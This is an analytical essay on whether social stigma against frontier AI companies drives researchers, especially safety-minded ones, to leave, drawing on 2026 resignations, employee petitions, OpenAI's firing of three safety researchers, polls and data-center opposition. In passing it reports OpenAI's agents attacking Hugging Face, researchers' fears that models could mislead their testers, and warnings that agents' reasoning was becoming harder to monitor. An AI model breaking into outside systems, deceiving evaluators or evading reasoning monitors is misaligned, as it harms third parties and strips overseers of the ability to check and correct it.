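Two more researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote that the world was in peril from several crises at once and that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and wrote in *The New York Times* that the company had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported both departures. The economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI the previous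 September. According to The American Bazaar, he was frustrated by what he saw as the company's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use.

In these accounts, none of the five gave other people's contempt as a reason for leaving. Hitzig and Cunningham objected to particular decisions at OpenAI, so a change of policy might have kept them. Outsiders didn't always admire the people who left. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of Sharma's letter, which had footnotes and ended with a poem, and quoted someone who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". If AI work already carried a strong stigma, people who gave it up would probably get a kinder reception.

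### Dissent among those who stayed

Coxon's resignation drew support from people who kept their jobs. The Associated Press reported that two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him within a day. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger did not resign, and many of his colleagues seem to have respected him for speaking. An employee can therefore say that the work might end humanity without being ostracized at the office or feeling obliged to quit.

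The employees who stay have considerable power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report of October 2, describes a small group of researchers who have repeatedly clashed with their companies over strategy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting it, including a California bill on independent audits. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition to slow the pace of development.

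One of OpenAI's investors told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is the closest evidence from 2026 to the process Wiblin describes, in which managers give way because they fear losing staff. But the investor was anonymous, and the researchers he had in mind wanted safety for their own reasons. Politicians and the public were also turning against AI, which gave executives other grounds to change course. OpenAI was also still willing to dismiss staff, and the day before the report appeared, it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

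On November 24, Axios published a second report, based on more than two dozen interviews. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that employees thought some unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and that some wanted all training of new models to stop. Researchers worried that models could mislead their testers. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that several employees feared their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and would choose profit over safety.

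These employees had seen models the public had not, so their fears cannot simply have come from public opinion. Andrew Curran, a commentator who knows people at the companies, thinks attitudes there began to change in June because of what the models did in internal tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. That was a month before the attack on Hugging Face and three months before Coxon's posts. Curran's only sources are his acquaintances, but if he has the date right, researchers became alarmed before the outcry, so it cannot have been the original cause.

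Politicians who responded to the second report treated the employees as witnesses to be protected. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear from them directly. This treatment may encourage more employees to speak, but it also means public anger was directed mainly at the companies' leaders and very little at the people who train the models.

### Pay, peers and people abroad

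Curi reports that competition for the best researchers drove a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Most employees earn far less, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards still averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

Companies pay these sums because few people can do the work and several rivals want to hire them. They would presumably pay as much if everyone admired AI researchers, so the sums are not a stigma premium like the one cigarette executives seem to earn. But they show how little an ordinary stigma premium would affect a company. Suppose Anthropic employed 1,000 researchers at $1.5 million a year each, and public hostility led all of them to demand 10 percent more. That would cost $150 million a year, or about 20 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Doubling their pay would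 cost about eight days' revenue. To slow the company much, stigma would have to make people refuse the work at any salary.

Great wealth might make such refusals more likely. A researcher with $10 million gains less from another million than new recruits of Coxon's generation would, and is freer to consider what her children will think of her. Anthropic's stock-market debut will give many employees that freedom as they become able to sell their shares. If they then leave, it will be difficult to know whether they did so out of shame, out of fear or because they no longer needed the pay.

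The available retention figures predate the incidents and resignations of 2026. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in May 2025 that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Reputation probably contributed to that, along with Anthropic's faster growth. But a researcher who moves from one AI company to another counts as a loss to the first, even though she is still in the industry.

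People who already have plenty of money may care more about their colleagues' esteem than about earning more. Many AI researchers live in or near San Francisco, where their friends and partners often work in the industry too, and where a job at OpenAI or Anthropic still impresses people. Goffman's point about expectations applies here, since strangers elsewhere can condemn a researcher whose friends consider her a success.

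Some people who join AI companies have thought carefully about the risks. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked back on about seven years at a foundation that had paid him to work out his views on AI. He took the job at Anthropic even though he had written a well-known report on how power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe.

Any stigma would also have to spread across borders. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, examined researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. Many of the Chinese graduates later worked for American companies, but their families and old friends may have heard little of the American argument about superintelligence. Chinese companies can also manage without American-trained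 researchers. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had never left China to study or work.

American companies can't always hire the foreigners they want. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to bring in skilled workers. The fee hardly matters to a company paying a researcher $1.5 million a year, but a smaller quota of visas would make it harder for AI companies to replace Americans who refused to work for them.

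### Which figures would show an effect?

Facebook offers a useful precedent. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In 2019 CNBC reported, from interviews with former recruiters, that the share of top-university graduates who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85 percent to between 35 and 55 percent. Facebook called the figures totally wrong and pointed out that its workforce had grown by 36 percent in a year. The acceptance rate could have fallen even as the workforce grew, because a company with enough applicants can make more offers.

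Comparable figures for AI companies would be the best evidence of whether stigma is reaching researchers. A company knows how many people turn down its offers, and often which employer they chose instead. If acceptance fell after September 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at companies that make medical or scientific AI, and the people who declined went to those companies, disrepute would be a plausible cause. If they went to Google DeepMind, stigma would only be moving talent among frontier developers. AI companies do not routinely publish these figures, and they have good reason not to, since a fall would alarm investors and encourage critics.

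Pay could also help measure stigma, but only if a study compared offers made to the same person. Otherwise, high pay caused by a shortage of talent, such as the hundreds of millions of dollars paid in 2025, would be mistaken for compensation for stigma. Exit interviews would be less reliable, because people who leave have a reason to hold back criticism if they want to keep their friends and shares.

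An experiment like Frank's could separate the effect of outside disapproval from that of conscience, but nobody seems to have published one for frontier AI. Researchers could ask computer science students how much more pay they would want for a job at OpenAI than for the same job at a weather forecasting company. Half the students would be told that the job would be public, and the other half would be asked to imagine that nobody they knew would ever learn where they worked. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much extra pay students want in return for facing other people's disapproval.

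## Does stigma drive safety-minded people out of the companies?

Stigma might mainly deter the people who worry most about AI from working at OpenAI or Anthropic, and leave the work to those who worry least. Economists call this adverse selection. In health insurance, for example, a price increase drives away the healthiest customers first and leaves the insurer with a sicker group.

### Who leaves and who takes their place

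Employees of AI companies differ in how much they worry about catastrophe. The argument assumes that stigma pushes out the worried employees faster than the others, that the company replaces them with people who worry less, and that a less worried staff would build AI more dangerously. Even if all of this is true, stigma does harm on balance only if this damage exceeds the combined value of any delay stigma causes and whatever the people who left do next.

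Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are safety-minded, meaning they would slow the company down to reduce the danger. Stigma drives out 40 percent of those 200 and 5 percent of the other 800, so 80 safety-minded employees and 40 others leave. The company hires 120 replacements, of whom six (5 percent) are safety-minded. It now has 126 safety-minded employees, and their share of the staff has fallen from 20 percent to 12.6 percent. To keep the share at 20 percent, 80 of the 120 replacements would have had to be safety-minded.

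The numbers are invented, and the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | People who leave | Safety-minded share afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 12.6% |
| 20% of recruits are safety-minded | 120 | 14.4% |
| Both groups leave at the same rate (12%) | 120 | 18.2% |
| The same thing happens a second time | 94 more | 8.0% |
| 5% of the safety-minded and 40% of the rest leave | 330 | 20.7% |

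Because the company replaces everyone it loses, stigma changes who works there without slowing it down. If it replaced only half of the 120, its labor would fall by 6 percent. On the earlier assumption that the speed of progress depends on labor to the power 0.4, work that would have taken 36 months would take a little under a month longer, and the company would have 77 fewer safety-minded employees.

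The least certain assumption is that safety-minded people feel the stigma most. They also have the best defense against it, because they can tell themselves and others that they are there to prevent a disaster, as the weapons scientists at Livermore did. Someone who joined for prestige can't say that and might leave first, as in the last row. But for now the disapproval comes largely from the safety-minded employees' own friends. Miller's arguments appeared on forums that people worried about AI read and most software engineers don't. Adverse selection could therefore be worst while the stigma is confined to those circles, and weaken if it spreads to the general public.

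### Experiments on immoral work

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested whether people who care more about morality avoid jobs that others consider immoral. They first compared wages across Swiss industries that survey participants rated from very moral to very immoral. Wages were 7 to 15 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on who chose and rated the industries. But industries like weapons and tobacco differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also created small labor markets in a laboratory, where they could change only the morality of the job.

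In 2017 the researchers recruited 240 participants in Zurich and first tested their honesty. Participants could earn more by reporting a higher die roll than they had seen. Another participant who trusted a false report earned nothing, and a charity lost the price of one child's malaria treatment. The researchers classified the 66 people who lied only for their own gain as less concerned with morality, and the other 174 as more concerned.

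Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs writing advice to a client. In some groups, the job was to recommend a good option. In others, it was to tell the client that the best choice was the one option out of ten that would leave the client with nothing and take a malaria treatment from the charity. After each round, everyone in the group saw a photograph of each member and whether that person had taken a job.

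Almost everyone wanted the harmless job. The less concerned participants asked for the harmful one in 91 percent of rounds, and the more concerned in 62 percent. The harmful job paid about 2.60 Swiss francs more per round, nearly double the wage the harmless job settled at. The gap between the two groups grew over time, even though those who refused could see others collecting the money.

Refusing in that experiment could prevent some harm, because some jobs stayed empty when people refused them. The second experiment, in 2023, is closer to the situation of an AI researcher whose company can replace her. It had 354 participants, and a computer filled any job that none of them took. The harmful job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths among American children and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. A worker could give up 0.20 francs to move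 a smaller donation, which the computer never did. Anyone who cared only about results should therefore have wanted the job, to limit the damage.

The more concerned participants still avoided the job, getting it in about 44 percent of rounds, compared with 65 percent for the less concerned. One person asked to leave the experiment on moral grounds and gave up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this would not change the donations. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people dislike being personally involved in immoral work, whatever effect their refusal has.

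This supports the adverse-selection argument, but the sorting was milder than in the worked example. If equal numbers of both types had competed, the more concerned would still have made up about 40 percent of those hired. Across the harmful job and a beneficial version of it, the more concerned workers paid to improve the outcome 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the less concerned. Oddly, workers overall paid more often in the harmful job than in the beneficial one. Higher wages may explain part of that, and some workers may have been trying to ease their consciences.

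These results may not apply directly to AI companies. The participants came from a pool of university students, played for small sums and had no careers or colleagues to lose. They all understood that the harmful job was harmful, while many AI researchers believe they are doing good. The honesty test is also weak evidence of whether someone fears superintelligence. And because participants could always see who had taken a job, the experiments cannot separate the fear of disapproval from private conscience.

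### Reasons to stay

80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice about working at these companies. Its original 2023 review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that many roles there had high potential to reduce the risks. The current version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), says "some roles" and sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It recommends considering work on technical safety, on the company's safety policies and governance, and on information security, such as preventing the theft of a model. People in those jobs have access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would outside. But the review also says that the great majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI development.

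That someone else would do it anyway is a weak excuse for taking a harmful job. A company that offers someone a job probably thinks she will do it better than the next candidate, so her acceptance makes a difference. By the same reasoning, a good safety researcher who resigns sets back safety work, and a good capabilities researcher who resigns slows the company a little. Stigma that drives out safety-minded employees therefore does more damage if most of them are doing safety work than if most are building larger models.

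80,000 Hours is less hopeful about changing a company's culture. It says the chance to do so should not be a big reason to take a job, because internal complaints and resignations often make no difference or backfire. It also warns that colleagues may gradually persuade a worried newcomer to worry less. If so, a company could end up with fewer safety-minded employees even if none of them quit.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that even about ten concerned people could do useful work at a company whose leaders care very little about the danger, as long as the precautions they proposed required few resources and didn't get in their colleagues' way. On that view, the percentage of safety-minded employees matters less than whether enough of them remain to do a few specific things. The company in the worked example would still have 126 of them, and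 losing the last ten would matter far more than losing the first 80.

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic for the work he would do there, helping to shape the character of its model Claude. He did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He already accepted most of the critics' description of the danger, so telling people like him that the danger is real will not deter them.

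### Do safety staff provide cover?

Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that safety researchers help AI companies do more harm. He thinks the researchers can never catch up with the growing complexity of the models their colleagues build, that their methods make products more useful, and that managers can move them to work they never agreed to do. He also objects to "safety-washing", in which visible safety research helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

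The claim about speed has some support. 80,000 Hours itself cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they like. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces the risk on balance. Nobody has measured either effect, so the disagreement is mostly about which one people expect to be larger.

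Another critic, in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, adds that no company has a workable way to control AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. A researcher who did discover something important might also have agreed not to take it outside the company.

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that jobs at these companies, including some outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. Another reader expected a worried researcher's replacement to be less skilled and less worried, and thought the company would still advertise its safety work almost as effectively. This reader thought that people in an organization gradually come to share beliefs, so a few persuasive people could make the whole staff more careful. He even recommended capabilities jobs, because colleagues would find it harder to dismiss a worried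 engineer than a safety specialist who talks about extinction.

Ellen doesn't deny that his advice would cause adverse selection. He wrote, "I'd rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs." He wants the companies to look as bad as he thinks they are, so that the public and the courts will restrict them. If that doesn't happen in time, the companies will continue without their most careful employees.

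He also said he would like safety researchers to become whistleblowers, but knew of none who had. The other reader answered that there was nothing to reveal yet, because everyone knew what the companies were trying to build and current models were not dangerous. That answer is out of date, because in 2026 there were secrets worth revealing, and outside investigators relied partly on people inside the companies to learn them.

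### When leaving helps the people who stay

Albert Hirschman discussed a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks were taking their business. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks. In his terms, exit (leaving) had weakened voice (complaining). But managers may ignore complaints from people they know will never leave, so voice works better when exit is possible.

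Hirschman thought that some organizations continue to affect people who leave them. A parent who moves her child out of a bad school still lives among the people that school educates. Similarly, a researcher who leaves OpenAI cannot escape what OpenAI builds. Hirschman argued that it makes sense for someone in that position to stay as long as she can prevent something worse, or else to leave and fight from outside. But he also saw that staying can fail, as it did when officials who doubted the Vietnam War became the Johnson administration's house dissenters. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and didn't have to act on them. Ellen fears that AI safety staff are in the same position.

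Exit can also strengthen voice. For decades, East Germany's critics moved to the West or were expelled, leaving few to organize protests. But in 1989 so many people left so visibly that those who stayed began demonstrating in large numbers, and Hirschman later revised his theory to account for this. By analogy, a resignation most helps protesters inside an AI company when it is public, former colleagues share the reasons given, and enough of them stay to take up the cause.

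### OpenAI in 2024

In the first months of 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Two of them had reportedly been dismissed over alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team on controlling superintelligence, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but he said the team had struggled to get enough. OpenAI closed the team and spread its work among other groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly when it neared AGI.

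Kokotajlo estimated in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* that by August only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety researchers were still there. The group had lost nearly half its members, more than the 40 percent in the worked example, in a year when the company as a whole was growing quickly. Stigma did not cause the departures, since those who explained why they left said they had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. But the departures show that a company can lose safety-minded employees much faster than other employees.

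Kokotajlo said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up", which is the kind of exit that weakens voice. He also described a chilling effect on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Some of the people who left, however, could then protest under their own names and in more detail than people still inside dared to. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Its demands included an anonymous way to report dangers to regulators and the public, and an end to agreements that prevent criticism, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of the signers withheld their names. All the signers still working at OpenAI did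 so.

OpenAI could evidently still recruit worried researchers after the departures of 2024. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led an influential July 2025 paper on monitoring what AI models write while they reason. Neither worked at OpenAI at the time, but both joined later. The example's assumption that only 5 percent of recruits are safety-minded therefore looks too pessimistic for safety teams.

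### A quiet exit and a loud petition

Anthropic clearly lost an internal voice for safety when Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026. His resignation letter said the world was in peril but asked Anthropic for no specific changes, so it left no demand for his former colleagues to take up or the company to answer. He planned to return to Britain and become invisible for a while.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September was different because he named the companies, gave his reasons and asked former colleagues to respond. Employees were soon signing the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the US government to slow AI development. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI said she had signed along with 1,385 others, in a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier AI companies, which would put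 the total workforce at about 14,000 to 17,000.

The petition let employees protest without giving up their jobs, and it directed its demand at the government instead of their employers. Signing took little sacrifice, so the number of signers is weak evidence of how many would make a large one. The petition still mattered because the signers worked at the companies. If stigma had already driven out 40 percent of them, about 830 would have been left to sign as current employees. The rest could have signed as former employees, but they would have been easier to dismiss as people who had already chosen the other side.

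### The three dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who had all publicly criticized the course of AI development in the weeks before. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak had written on September 11 that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

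OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, violated its policies and broken the trust their work required. It had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. In a further statement on October 9, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which sensitive information it meant.

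The researchers described events differently. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied leaking any.

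In a joint letter, the three also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's less monitorable models. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". That phrase is consistent with both accounts, because conduct that managers had long tolerated may still have violated a written policy. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

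The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to let its safety researchers talk to others in the field. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thought most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of how OpenAI had treated employees before, but he allowed that OpenAI might have legal or ethical reasons for not explaining itself. Neither side published enough evidence to settle what happened.

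OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and whatever its reason, stigma did not drive them out. They thought their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they were right, OpenAI has lost more dissent than a count of its safety-minded employees would suggest, because frightened people who stay may contribute as little to a protest as people who have left.

Public attention gave the three some protection. Lawmakers took notice, and OpenAI had to repeat its commitments in public. A company is presumably more reluctant to dismiss critics if it expects an outcry. Anger at a company can therefore make dissent safer, but outsiders who regarded all of OpenAI's employees as accomplices would have had little reason to defend the three.

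### Could stigma spare safety jobs or better companies?

Critics might reduce adverse selection by condemning only capabilities work. But a company can call many jobs safety work, and some real safety work makes its products better. Safety researchers might also feel tainted by their employer even if critics formally exempted them. In the second Zurich experiment, morally concerned participants similarly avoided the harmful job even though they could have used it to reduce the harm. An exemption would be more convincing if critics visibly supported safety staff who spoke up, as some did with the three researchers at OpenAI.

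Stigma could also spare companies that behave better. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both left OpenAI in 2024 and joined Anthropic to work on safety. Suppose a second company, with the same size and mix of staff as the one in the worked example, escapes the stigma and hires the 80 safety-minded people who leave the first. It would then have 280 safety-minded employees out of 1,080, or about 26 percent. The first company's share would still fall to 12.6 percent. Because the first company would also replace everyone who left, the two companies together would employ 80 more people than before, so a selective stigma could make the industry larger.

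Whether gathering careful people at one favored company makes the world safer depends on where the danger comes from. If the first company to reach superintelligence will decide how things go, it would help to have the most careful people at the favored company, assuming it is also ahead. But if any company could cause a catastrophe, taking careful people away from the worst one would be dangerous. A favored company also becomes harder to criticize from inside, because its employees can always point to a worse rival.

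Safety-minded people who leave can also go to organizations that don't build frontier models. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI who became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. The company loses people who make such moves, but they keep working on AI safety. Outside organizations still depend on people inside the companies. METR could examine OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access, and it needed someone like Korbak there to answer its questions.

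## Has frontier AI lost its social license?

The AI industry has lost part of its social license, the public acceptance it needs beyond its legal permits. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 voters in about 40 communities restricted the data centers that AI companies depend on. But the industry has kept most of its customers, and opponents of data centers complain far more about electricity bills, water and noise than about superintelligence.

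### How Panama closed a copper mine

In October 2023 Panama approved a new contract with First Quantum, the Canadian company that ran Cobre Panamá, one of the world's largest copper mines. The mine accounted for about 5 percent of Panama's economy, and First Quantum had spent roughly $10 billion on it. Tens of thousands of people marched against the contract, which they thought was corrupt, bad for forests and water, and too generous to a foreign company. Protesters blocked highways, and fishermen in small boats blocked coal shipments to the mine's power plant.

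The legislature soon banned new metal-mining concessions. In late November the Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional, and the government ordered the mine to close. But in 2025 Panama's next president said he was open to restarting it on better terms for the country, so even this closure may turn out to be part of a negotiation.

AI companies have lost much less than First Quantum did. Town councils have refused them sites, a governor has delayed their permits, some customers have left, and politicians have won elections while attacking data centers.

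### What do Americans think of AI companies?

In February 2026, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in U.S. companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Fifty-nine percent said "not too much" or "none", and only 8 percent said "a great deal" or "quite a bit". Both figures were the same as in August 2024, but the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had risen from 62 to 67 percent. People who distrust AI companies therefore don't necessarily trust the government to restrain them.

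Other surveys found opinion getting worse. According to Gallup (2026), which runs a yearly poll with Bentley University, 39 percent of Americans believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. The increase mostly reversed an improvement since 2023, when the figure was 40 percent. Gallup also asked, in wording published by Bentley University, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31 percent answered "not at all". But the question covers any business that uses AI, such as an insurer or a bank, so the result is weak evidence of how people view the companies that build it.

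Two polls from September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, covered the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent of respondents, and 54 percent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8 percent said too slowly. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in which people wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted it to stop completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI to compete, and to do so faster than China. Most respondents were therefore far from treating AI development as taboo, since people who accept a taboo don't want their own country to break it first.

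Americans also judge AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, but about twice as many saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

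None of these polls asked about the people who build AI. Miller's theory depends on whether Americans would think less of a neighbor who worked at OpenAI, and no major pollster seems to have published an answer. The closest evidence is Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, in which 59 percent of Americans had a positive view of the computer industry in 2025, the second-best score among 25 sectors. That rating predates the events of 2026 and covers everyone from laptop makers to software companies, but it suggests that a job in computing still carried plenty of prestige.

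Opinion of AI companies has also split by party. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on a yearly ranking of corporate reputations by Axios and Harris, says that Republicans and Democrats viewed these companies similarly in 2024, but Democrats' views have since become much worse while Republicans' have improved. If a stigma formed mainly among Democrats, AI companies could still find political allies, investors and recruits elsewhere.

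### Do people think AI is immoral?

A person can want AI development to slow down without thinking it is wrong to build AI. Psychologists test for moral conviction by asking whether someone would still object to a practice if it were safe and useful, if it were rare, or if everyone in the country where it happened accepted it. Someone who would object in all three cases is probably not just weighing harms and benefits.

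*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* put such questions to representative samples of Americans. Between 6 and 44 percent opposed AI outright, depending on its use, and most opponents' answers suggested a moral objection. Their attitudes to different uses also tended to be similar, as if they had one general feeling about AI. Yet they usually defended their position with practical arguments. Some people who complain about a data center's water use may similarly have a deeper objection that is harder to put into words, although the researchers did not study data centers.

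Moral opposition also predicted behavior. The researchers invited some participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would have benefited them. People whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation stronger used AI 42 percent less. Advocates of a stigma would hope to find moral opposition that lasts more than a year and leads people to forgo a benefit.

But few people hold it. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose using AI. The introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), an essay by one of the researchers, stresses that those who moralize AI are a minority, however loud.

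Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI and found that perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability accounted for 91 percent of the differences in how acceptable the uses were. This is compatible with a minority disliking all AI, because average acceptance can vary between uses even if some people reject every use. It also means a company can probably make a product more acceptable by making it safer or more useful.

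Both studies are mainly about using AI. Someone who thinks it is wrong to have an AI lover may have no opinion of the engineers who trained the model. Miller needs people to condemn the engineers' work even when its products are pleasant and useful, and nobody seems to have measured how many do.

### Who quit ChatGPT?

OpenAI said that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million that October, while most Americans distrusted AI companies. Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew, quoted by The Next Web (2026), said Americans had a "complex relationship with AI" because they were using it more despite their doubts.

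The largest boycott began at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that the research firm Sensor Tower estimated a 295 percent rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app from one day to the next. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, that count included people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website.

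The damage was smaller than these figures suggest. Removals can quadruple and still be few if hardly anyone removes the app on a normal day. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* (2026) reports that new downloads fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday. But they had risen by 14 percent just before the news, so by Sunday they were only about 6 percent below their level before that rise.

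The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* describes a much bigger hypothetical boycott in which 10 million people, about 1 percent of ChatGPT's users, leave. If one in twenty of those leaving had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, or roughly $10 million a month. Over a year, that comes to 0.4 percent of the $30 billion in revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026.

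Many of those who left seem to have switched to a competitor. Anthropic's Claude app climbed more than 20 places to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, although the analytics firm Similarweb cautioned that the Pentagon dispute might not fully explain its growth. QuitGPT punished one frontier AI company for a particular decision and rewarded another. It may have made OpenAI more careful about military contracts, but it gave neither company a reason to stop building more powerful models. There seem to be no published figures on how many users left for good.

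Businesses have kept buying AI too. The share of American companies that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from under 4 percent in late 2023 to about 9 percent in mid-2025. Most of Anthropic's large revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from businesses.

### The neighbors who said no

People can't ignore a data center next door the way they can ignore ChatGPT, and local governments usually have to approve its construction. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed those projects in the first three months of 2026, matching the total for all of 2025. There were 833 opposition groups in 49 states. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the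 planned investment halted in the third quarter at about $64 billion.

These totals are hard to compare because a delayed project may still go ahead, and developers sometimes propose more sites than they mean to use. But in Pennsylvania, local opposition has stopped or delayed more than a quarter of over 90 planned projects, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*. One resident said developers had offered households $10,000 each for their support.

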